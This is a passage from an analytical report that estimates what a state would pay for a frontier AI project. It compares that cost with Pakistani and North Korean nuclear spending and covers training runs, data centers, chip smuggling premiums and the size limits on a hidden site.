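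The often-quoted $3.2 billion covers missiles as well as nuclear weapons. UPI's report breaks it down into up to $1.5 billion for nuclear weapons and $1.7 billion for missiles. A Reuters story that NDTV carried the same month gives South Korea's estimate as "$1.1 billion to $3.2 billion overall". The low end of that range excludes missiles and the high end includes them, so the range is not a margin of error.

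*3,000 experts run NK nuclear program* (Lee, 2012) reports a much higher estimate from an unnamed nuclear expert, who said North Korea had spent at least $6.58 billion on its nuclear program by then. This includes $2.72 billion for operating the plutonium and uranium plants, which the breakdowns of the lower totals don't list. Operating costs explain only part of the gap, because the expert also estimated that building facilities, including those for enrichment, cost $2 billion. The lower totals include about half as much for this, $0.8–1.1 billion. The expert assumed that North Korea could get technology and materials without difficulty, and said that buying them in secret would have cost far more.

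North Korea's GDP was $28.4 billion in 2014, according to South Korea's central bank. A cost of $1.1–1.6 billion over fifty years is $22–32 million a year, or about 0.1% of that GDP. Including missiles raises the share to about 0.2%. The unnamed expert's total, spread over forty years, would be about 0.6% of GDP a year.

Spending in a single year can be far above a fifty-year average. North Korea held two nuclear tests in 2016. At the institute's own price, they cost $220–320 million, or about 1% of GDP, excluding everything else the program did that year. The estimate that gives the lowest average share of GDP therefore also implies a peak around ten times that average.

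### How ICAN gets its yearly figure

ICAN's estimates for North Korea are far higher and remarkably steady. They were $620 million for 2019, in Asia Economy's *North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development Last Year*, and $642 million for 2021, as CTV News reported. The newest figure, for 2025, is $656 million. The steadiness comes from the method, which is one multiplication:

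nuclear spending = national income × 35% × 6%

ICAN estimates North Korea's nuclear spending by taking 35% of national income as military spending and 6% of military spending as nuclear spending, which comes to 2.1% of national income. For 2025, it started from the South Korean central bank's estimate of North Korea's 2024 income, 44.4 trillion South Korean won. That gives 15.5 trillion won for the military (misprinted in the report as 1.55 trillion, which doesn't affect the result) and 932 billion won, or $656 million, for nuclear weapons.

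The central bank has since estimated the income for 2025 at 48.5 trillion won, or $33.8 billion, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The same multiplication would now give about $710 million. ICAN's figure therefore rises when South Korean economists estimate that the North's economy has grown, or when the won strengthens against the dollar, but it would not change if North Korea doubled its output of warheads.

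Both percentages are old. The 35% is a South Korean think tank's estimate for 2009. VOA's *Less Than 1 Aircraft Carrier?* says military spending is usually estimated at about a quarter of GDP, and using that figure would cut the nuclear share from 2.1% to 1.5%. The 6% comes from Blair and Brown, who estimated North Korea's core nuclear spending in 2011 at $500 million and divided it by military spending of $8.8 billion. They don't explain how they got the $500 million, and they warn of wide margins of error. ICAN's yearly figure is, in effect, their estimate scaled up with North Korea's national income.

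In Ploughshares' *Why What We Don't Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem*, Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed ICAN's method, acknowledges its limits and calls the results a best estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticized Blair and Brown's study, arguing that even the total defense spending of countries like Pakistan and North Korea is hard to quantify and that guessing at the nuclear part is nearly impossible.

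ICAN's estimate of 2.1% a year is about twenty times the 0.1% implied by the lowest South Korean total. Some difference is reasonable, because Blair and Brown's core cost includes missiles and the running of the arsenal, and a country with an estimated 60 warheads should be spending more than it did in the 1980s. But five years of spending at ICAN's rate would equal South Korean officials' entire $3.2 billion estimate for nuclear weapons and missiles up to the mid-2010s. One of the two estimates is probably badly wrong, and there is no good way to tell which.

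### Missiles and unpaid labor

Missiles affect the North Korean figures more than any other item. Yang cites Bruce Bennett, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who estimated that each launch costs $20–30 million for an intercontinental missile, $10–15 million for a mid-range one and $3–5 million for a short-range one. In 2022, North Korea launched about 50 short-range missiles, five intermediate-range ones and eight suspected intercontinental ones. At Bennett's prices, those launches cost $360–565 million. According to Daum's *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles*, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses estimated more than $560 million for the year, so it may have used prices near the top of a similar range.

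That would be nearly 2% of GDP for missile launches alone, and most of what ICAN estimates the whole nuclear program costs in a year. Earlier estimates were much lower. South Korea's defense ministry valued the first 31 ballistic missiles that Kim Jong Un tested at $97 million, or about $3 million each, though nearly all of them were shorter-range missiles.

All these prices may be too high, because North Korea doesn't pay for labor as other countries do. Kim Min-gyu, a former North Korean diplomat, told Reuters that "their workforce works for free" and that the country makes everything except a few key imported parts. Yang reports the same criticism of the South Korean totals, that labor and land cost far less in the North. According to Jang, in *North Korea*, a North Korean propaganda outlet put the cost of missiles at less than a tenth of foreign estimates. The outlet had an obvious motive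 to give a low number, but the foreign estimates could plausibly be too high.

Dividing by GDP corrects for some of this. Jones's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* explains that South Korea's central bank values North Korean output at South Korean prices because the North has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. If the analysts who priced the weapons also used South Korean or world prices, both the weapons' cost and GDP are inflated, and the cost as a share of GDP may be about right. If someone found out what North Korea really paid, dividing that sum by the central bank's GDP estimate would understate the burden.

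Free labor would do little to help North Korea buy chips for a frontier AI project. The country would need foreign currency, and VOA puts its 2015 exports at only $2 billion. Its nuclear program shows that a very poor state can direct its own workers and factories toward a weapon for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that such a state could pay for imports on the same scale.

Spending that share of GDP doesn't seem to have strained the government much. Curtis Melvin, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told VOA that if the South Korean estimate was correct, North Korea could probably absorb the cost without much resentment among its elites. So even North Korea may have been willing to pay more.

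For Pakistan, a reasonable estimate is 0.4% of GDP a year for an established arsenal with its missiles. For North Korea, 1–2% of GDP in an expensive year is a more useful figure than the fifty-year average, although it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The table lists the main estimates, with yearly averages where only a total exists.

| Program and period | Total | Yearly cost | Share of GDP per year | Reliability |
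|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, first weapons and tests, 1972–1999 | Under $1.6 billion | Under $60 million | Under 0.2% | Low: inferred from two officials' statements |
| Pakistan, arsenal and missiles, 2011 | – | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | Moderate: based on a journalist's budget figures |
| Pakistan, 2011, with health and environmental damage | – | $2.0–2.2 billion | 1% | Low: no derivation for the damage |
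| Pakistan, 2012 | – | $2.5 billion | 1.1% | Low: no clear method |
| Pakistan, 2014–15 | – | $1.15 billion | 0.4% | Moderate: itemized, but includes civilian work |
| Pakistan, 2025 | – | $1.5 billion | 0.4% | Moderate: assumes a tenth of military spending |
| North Korea, nuclear weapons only, about 50 years | $1.1–1.6 billion | $22–32 million | 0.1% | Low: items and total fit poorly |
| North Korea, with missiles | Up to $3.2 billion | About $65 million | 0.2% | Low: same basis, plus missiles |
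| North Korea, nuclear program with running costs, to 2012 | $6.6 billion | About $165 million | 0.6% | Very low: one unnamed expert |
| North Korea, arsenal and missiles, 2025 | – | $656 million | 2.1% | Very low: scaled up from a 2011 guess |

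## Pricing a frontier AI project: training runs, research and data centers

The cost of frontier AI is easier to establish than the secret nuclear budgets of Pakistan and North Korea, because companies pay for most frontier AI and tell investors a good deal about their spending. Published figures still range from a few million dollars to half a trillion, mostly because they cover different things. The lowest are for a single training run. Including research and staff can make the total ten times larger, and a project that also has to buy its own data centers costs far more.

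### The cost of one training run

Chips outlast the run that a developer buys them for, so the cost of a run depends on the accounting. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, count only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. They assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more computation for the same money. The hardware part of the cost is:

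value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The value per chip includes its share of the servers and networking, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run. (It is higher than 28% because the loss shrinks as the value does.)

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. If it was two years old when training began, its value had fallen to about $420 million, and a three-month run would use up 8% of that, or $34 million. Their own estimate for the run, which includes electricity, is $40 million.

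The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is fair for a company that will use the chips for other work, but a government that starts with no chips would have to spend the $800 million unless it can rent them. Cottier and colleagues also priced runs at cloud rental rates, which gave estimates about twice the cost of wear and energy.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute when they were released. It found that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

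Growth since then seems to have been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of wear and energy costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced a run costing eighteen times as much as GPT-4 by that date, so the actual rate was about twofold a year. But Poleg warns that the data cover only some models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little data exists on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Including the missing models could only raise the record. Cottier and colleagues also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run as early as 2024.

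Another way to price a run is to start from its size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the run's total FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. For Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, they assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that most training runs at 15–35% of peak speed. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much as GPT-4. At 35% of peak speed, that takes 320 million chip-hours, which would cost $480 million to $960 million to rent. Rental prices are about double the cost of ownership, so this estimate agrees fairly well with Poleg's chart.

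### Why DeepSeek's price misleads

The same calculation shows that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could plausibly have spent only a few million dollars on a single run to train a strong model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth as much as Grok 3, so the rent comes to $5–10 million at the same speed.

The price of the training run is a poor guide to what a state would have to pay. It leaves out the cost of buying the chips. A developer needs about 2,200 of them to finish the run in two months, and at roughly $31,000 each they cost $70 million. The price also leaves out the developer's earlier research into what would work. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which estimates the cost of a frontier project for a coalition of allied democracies, calls the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 wildly misleading for this purpose. Leicht also argues that training has become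 much more expensive since 2025, and that a frontier developer now needs a lot of compute to run its own coding agents, which do much of the research.

### Research and staff

Denain and Wu measured how much spending a count of final training runs alone would miss. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then priced the final runs of each company's released models, allowing three months between the spending and the release.

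| Company and period | Research compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The Chinese percentages are rough. Much of MiniMax's share comes from its Hailuo video models, whose compute is very uncertain. Without them, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from outside, so its full research bill was probably higher.

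Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller difference, multiplying the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to cover the whole development of a model. The later figures imply multiples of about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because these figures include research that led to no particular model, but a state has to pay for that research too.

A developer that trails the leaders can read their papers, hire their staff and train on the output of their models, so it should need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of its spending to final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

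The totals are better evidence than the shares. OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much on research compute as the two followers did. But neither follower had matched the frontier, so they spent less but also lagged behind, as Pakistan had.

Staff used to be nearly as expensive as chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, assuming median compensation of $330,000 a year. Compute bills have since grown much faster than staff numbers. Awesome Capital (2026) reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The remaining 30% covers staff and all other expenses, which Epoch AI could not separate for Anthropic. Compute made up 57–70% of spending at each of the three companies compared, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

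A state project could expect something similar, with perhaps a fifth to a third of its budget going on people and overheads.

### The cost of a data center

Analysts usually price AI data centers by the gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. That gigawatt is IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. The whole facility needs 20–50% more power for cooling and other overheads, so the price per gigawatt of total power is lower. For example, Epoch AI's older figures were $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

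For a yearly budget, the cost of owning the site is more useful than the purchase price, because it spreads that price over the life of the equipment and adds the cost of capital. Epoch AI estimates it at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. The estimate depends mostly on how long the servers last, rising to about $13 billion if they have to be replaced after three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. A project that has to keep up with the frontier would be closer to $13 billion.

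At the 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total annual cost. Very cheap power therefore gives a country only a slight price advantage, although the availability of power can still determine how soon a site opens.

Borrowing for a real project provides a check on the model. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic's use, and lent another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers to hold such equipment. Per gigawatt, that is up to $34.5 billion for chips and about $10.6 billion for data centers. The total of up to $45 billion is somewhat above the model's $38 billion, but the two would match if the chip purchase were about 1.25 gigawatts.

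The largest sites have now passed one gigawatt. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which xAI became part of, and has computing power equal to almost 1.5 million H100s. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *AI data centers updates*, and are for the latest date on which each site has a cost estimate.

| Site | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
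|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | August 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | $32,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | October 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | $31,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | $79,000 |

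All four come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI applied a standard rate rather than finding each site's actual cost. At that rate, the current Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The last column depends mainly on the chips. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but does less computation, because Amazon's chips do less per watt than Nvidia's newest. Horinger runs on Huawei's chips and costs about two and a half times as much as Abilene per unit of computing power, though this may overstate the gap if building in China costs less than the standard rate. These differences make gigawatts alone a poor guide to what a project can train.

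As recently as March 2025, the leading cluster was the first Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and, at today's cost per megawatt, would cost about $86 billion.

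### What the big companies spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report to investors. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, including about $220 billion by Amazon. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely.

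The four companies' spending in 2026 equals about 2.3% of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. About 30% of the money goes abroad, judging by the split Epoch AI uses, so spending inside the United States is closer to 1.6% of GDP. Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to its other businesses. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending worldwide to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of world GDP.

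A state that wants a frontier project does not have to match any of these totals, because most of the equipment serves customers, many of whom have no connection with frontier models. Google rents out about half of its AI computing through its cloud business, and Meta uses a large share of its own to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world total, or 1.9 gigawatts, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

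The developers' own spending is a better guide. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, these totals also include the cost of answering customers' requests.

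A state could perhaps run its project for half of OpenAI's bill, or $25 billion a year, although the half is a guess. It would not need to serve hundreds of millions of users, but it would still have to run models. Modern training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and most of the compute in that stage goes to running the model. The project's coding agents would also need compute, and the government would presumably want to use the models it has paid for.

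This smaller bill could still be harder to pay without revenue from customers. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, enough to cover its whole compute bill at the third-quarter rate.

### A coalition's project, item by item

Leicht gives the most detailed public estimate for a government starting almost from nothing, about $500 billion over four years. Leicht imagines the European Union, Canada and Australia building a frontier developer together, after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. Leicht does not believe any of these governments could fund the project alone.

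| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips, in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Power generation and grid improvements | $10 billion |
| Energy | $3 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

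The items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht admits to not being an expert on data centers and claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude. The main assumption is that the coalition needs about as much compute as one large American developer is already scheduled to build. The coalition would use less of it to serve customers and perhaps more for research.

The compute figure is reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate Abilene. That estimate rose by $7.8 billion when the site added about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the autumn, or $77,000 per chip including the building. Three million chips at that price would cost about $230 billion, so Leicht has added 20–30%, on the grounds that an inexperienced builder pays more and that the project would have to compete with existing buyers for chips.

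But Leicht's power figure looks too low. Each chip at Abilene accounts for about 2 kilowatts of IT power, so three million would need 6 gigawatts before cooling, whereas Leicht allows 5–6 gigawatts in total. The $3 billion for energy would also cover only about one year of electricity at full size, and the project would run for several years. Correcting both would change the total cost by only a few percent.

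The staff costs are the weakest part of Leicht's estimate. Leicht plans for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to $3–5 billion over four years, but budgets $10 billion. Another 3,000 technical staff cost $40 billion, or $3.3 million a year per person, ten times the median that Cottier and colleagues used. Leicht argues that a public project has no valuable shares to offer, so it has to pay in cash what American companies pay in stock. That would justify a high figure, though perhaps not this one. At half that pay, the technical staff would still cost $20 billion.

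An authoritarian government might not need to spend $80 billion to keep voters' support, and a country with no AI companies worth buying would save another $25 billion. Without those two items, the total falls to $380–405 billion, or about $100 billion a year. But an authoritarian government would probably find it harder to recruit from American companies, and Leicht's plan depends on those recruits for their unpublished knowledge.

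Even with this funding, Leicht expects the coalition to need about two years after launch to deploy a frontier model, if things go well. Leicht also doubts that a cheaper version would serve the same purpose. A developer that stays some months behind depends on learning from the leading models, and it has much less to copy if their owners stop releasing them.

### What a national project could have bought

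Berg and Ho instead started with a budget and estimated how much computing it would buy. Their July 2025 sketch assumes the NASA-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years. It also assumes that 80% of the money goes to hardware and that chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year. All the chips running together for 100 days would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The Manhattan-sized budget of $122 billion a year would buy half as much computing.

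They also projected that Nvidia's sales to American customers would reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP based on the two results, which is ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, and estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts of power.

The American government has not pooled the companies' chips into one project, so the forecast remains untested, but its assumptions are easier to check against 2026. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend an average of around $230 billion a year on AI hardware. If the four big companies all put 65% of their spending into servers and networking, as Google does, and 70% of that stays in the United States, they will buy about $330 billion of equipment there this year. Private investors would then have supplied more money than the forecast required, without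 a national emergency.

The sketch was too optimistic about power. At Abilene, each H100-equivalent takes about 0.8 kilowatts of IT capacity. At that rate, 27 million would take 22 gigawatts, more than the 15.7 gigawatts that the 99 large AI data centers tracked by Epoch AI have in total. The sketch's estimate was lower partly because Berg and Ho counted average use, at 40% of capacity, while a site must be able to supply its peak. They also assumed that chips would become 40% more energy-efficient every year.

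Existing computing power is also split among many owners. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days if it did nothing else, which is a twentieth of their target. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site at the end of 2027 would still fall short by a factor of about five. Only a government that pooled companies' chips could close the gap by then, and few countries have companies with enough chips for this.

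### Four price levels

These estimates suggest four yearly budgets for judging what a state could afford: $0.5 billion, $5 billion, $25 billion and $125 billion. All four assume that the state can buy chips at ordinary prices.

The computing capacity a state can get from each budget depends on how it pays. A state that leases equipment, or replaces it at a steady pace, pays about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. A newcomer that buys everything outright pays $38 billion per gigawatt before it can start. The table shows the capacity in both cases, assuming about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, as at Abilene. It excludes staff costs, which would reduce every figure by a fifth to a third.

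| Budget per year | Share of US GDP | Capacity it can sustain | Capacity it can buy outright in one year | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.002% | 0.06 GW (70,000 H100-equivalents) | 0.013 GW (16,000) | Two to four times the research compute bill of Z.ai or MiniMax |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.6 GW (700,000) | 0.13 GW (160,000) | OpenAI's research compute in 2024 |
| $25 billion | 0.08% | 2.9 GW (3.5 million) | 0.7 GW (800,000) | Half of OpenAI's compute bill in 2026 |
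| $125 billion | 0.4% | 15 GW (18 million) | 3.3 GW (4 million) | Leicht's coalition, or the Manhattan Project's peak share |

A budget of half a billion dollars a year is enough to follow the frontier competently. If a tenth of it goes to final training runs, the project has $50 million a year for them, slightly more than the hardware wear and energy cost of training GPT-4, and today's chips do more computation per dollar. The European Union plans five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the European think tank interface. At Abilene's prices, one gigafactory would cost about $3 billion to build and $0.7 billion a year to own, which is roughly the scale of this budget.

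A state spending $5 billion a year would have had a frontier project in 2024. In late 2026, it could put about $500 million of that into final training runs, enough to rent the chips for one run the size of Grok 3's. It would be roughly two years behind the leaders in spending, but probably less far behind in capability if it could copy what they had learned.

The lowest budget that plausibly supports a frontier project today is $25 billion. It could sustain 1.5 times the computing capacity that OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. But a state that bought its own equipment would get less than a gigawatt in the first year and would need more than four years to reach 2.9 gigawatts, by which time its oldest chips would be due for replacement. Leasing avoids the delay but usually costs more than owning. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for the first Colossus data center and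 part of the second, a price that Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium. The minimum budget is also rising, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The highest budget, $125 billion a year, is for a state or coalition that starts with almost nothing and wants to catch up within a few years. A project that already had its data centers could not easily spend that much, because the money would sustain 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Even the 4 million that a newcomer could buy outright in its first year would equal a fifth of the world total.

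## What secrecy, penalties and scarce chips add to the price

The budgets from $0.5 billion to $125 billion a year assume that a state can buy chips openly at ordinary prices. A state acting against an international regime usually can't, so it must pay extra for chips or make its own. It must also keep the project small enough to hide or accept penalties, and it will wait longer for staff and electricity. The extra cost of chips and a hidden site can be expressed fairly well in dollars, but penalties only roughly and lost time hardly at all.

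### Who makes the chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the best logic dies, using machines from ASML of the Netherlands. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, where Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company matches its scale or yield. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. The four governments involved could therefore cut a state off from the best chips if they agreed on a ban and enforced it well.

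A few large customers also buy most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. A state that designed its own chip would have to compete with them for factory time, even if nobody had banned it from buying. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Less than a fifth went to all other countries, so few governments could start a frontier AI project by seizing chips already on their territory.

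### What buyers pay for restricted chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and prices there give a rough idea of how much a ban adds to the cost. In April 2026 a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is a premium of about 80%. Late in 2025 the same server cost about 4 million yuan in China, only about 14% more than in the United States. The ban was in force at both times, but in between, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and the black-market supply shrank. Strong demand from Chinese technology companies also raised the price, but the timing suggests that the premium depends heavily on how well a ban is enforced.

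Other reports put the premium higher. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives an American price of around $400,000, which would make the premium 175%. The two Chinese prices nearly agree, so most of the difference comes from the American price used. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices through the end of 2025 at up to one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers built around the A100, a five-year-old Nvidia chip, also rose in price, roughly tripling to as much as $82,000.

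The premium applies only to hardware. If hardware makes up a fraction *h* of the cost of computing power and the restricted price is *p* times the open price, a project that would normally cost *C* costs:

*C* × (1 + *h* × (*p* − 1))

Berg and Ho assumed that *h* was 80%. At that value, an 80% premium raises the total cost by about 65%, and a 175% premium raises it by 140%. A frontier AI project that might cost $25 billion a year today would then cost $41–60 billion.

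But probably no one could buy that many chips on a black market. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. That was roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and it took many sellers about two years. A $25 billion project would need 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Trying to buy several times the known black-market supply would push the price far above anything on record, so the $41–60 billion estimate is better read as a minimum.

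It is unclear whether an international regime would raise or lower the premium. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, but most countries would presumably forbid it under a treaty. A chip registry would also make missing chips easier to notice. On the other hand, Chinese companies bid up prices because they can earn money from the chips. If a treaty stopped most companies from training large models, they would demand fewer chips, and a government buying in secret would have fewer competitors.

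### Building a chip industry

A state that can't buy enough chips has to make them, and China's experience suggests that this is slow. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. But Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same two years. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, so the overall gap would only halve while the memory gap shrank about sevenfold.

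The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. The Council argues for keeping export controls, so it has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but its estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's.

Money has not been China's main problem in chipmaking. The third round of its principal state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, in 2024. Yet Huawei still relies on older manufacturing processes. It hopes to catch up with a stacked chip design, but its first chip to use that design is not due until 2030. A smaller state would have to start without China's engineers, factories and home market. No state has built a full chip industry alone, so the cost for such a state is unknown.

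Computing power also costs more with Chinese chips. Huawei's Horinger site costs about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,000 at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 at a total cost of $13.3 billion, or $94,000 per H100-equivalent.

A chip factory also doesn't suit a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory might become feasible if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power. Even then, it would be larger and easier to detect than the data center it supplied.

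### The price of a hidden project

Secrecy limits a project's size more than it raises the price of each part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Below that size, a data center increasingly resembles an ordinary commercial building, and there are far more buildings to check. They cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

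The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one open-source test, in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones are harder to identify, and notes that satellites can't see the chips inside. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than either figure suggests, since they have better images and other sources. As chips become more efficient, a data center below the limit can also provide more computing power. At Abilene's efficiency, 10 megawatts already supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

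Those limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal. Records of chip sales don't rule out a site of either size. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. More work could probably identify the owners of most of the other 4.5 million, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chip's location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers sites that house only 15% of the total.

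The table shows the cost of both sizes. The first row is based on Epoch AI's smuggling data. Servers in the two largest alleged cases were worth about $15,000 and $18,000 per H100-equivalent at manufacturers' prices, and a batch of smuggled chips worth over $1 billion sold in China for about $23,000 each. The other rows cover the whole site, including buildings and cooling, and the third row adds the 65–140% increase calculated above to the cost at Abilene.

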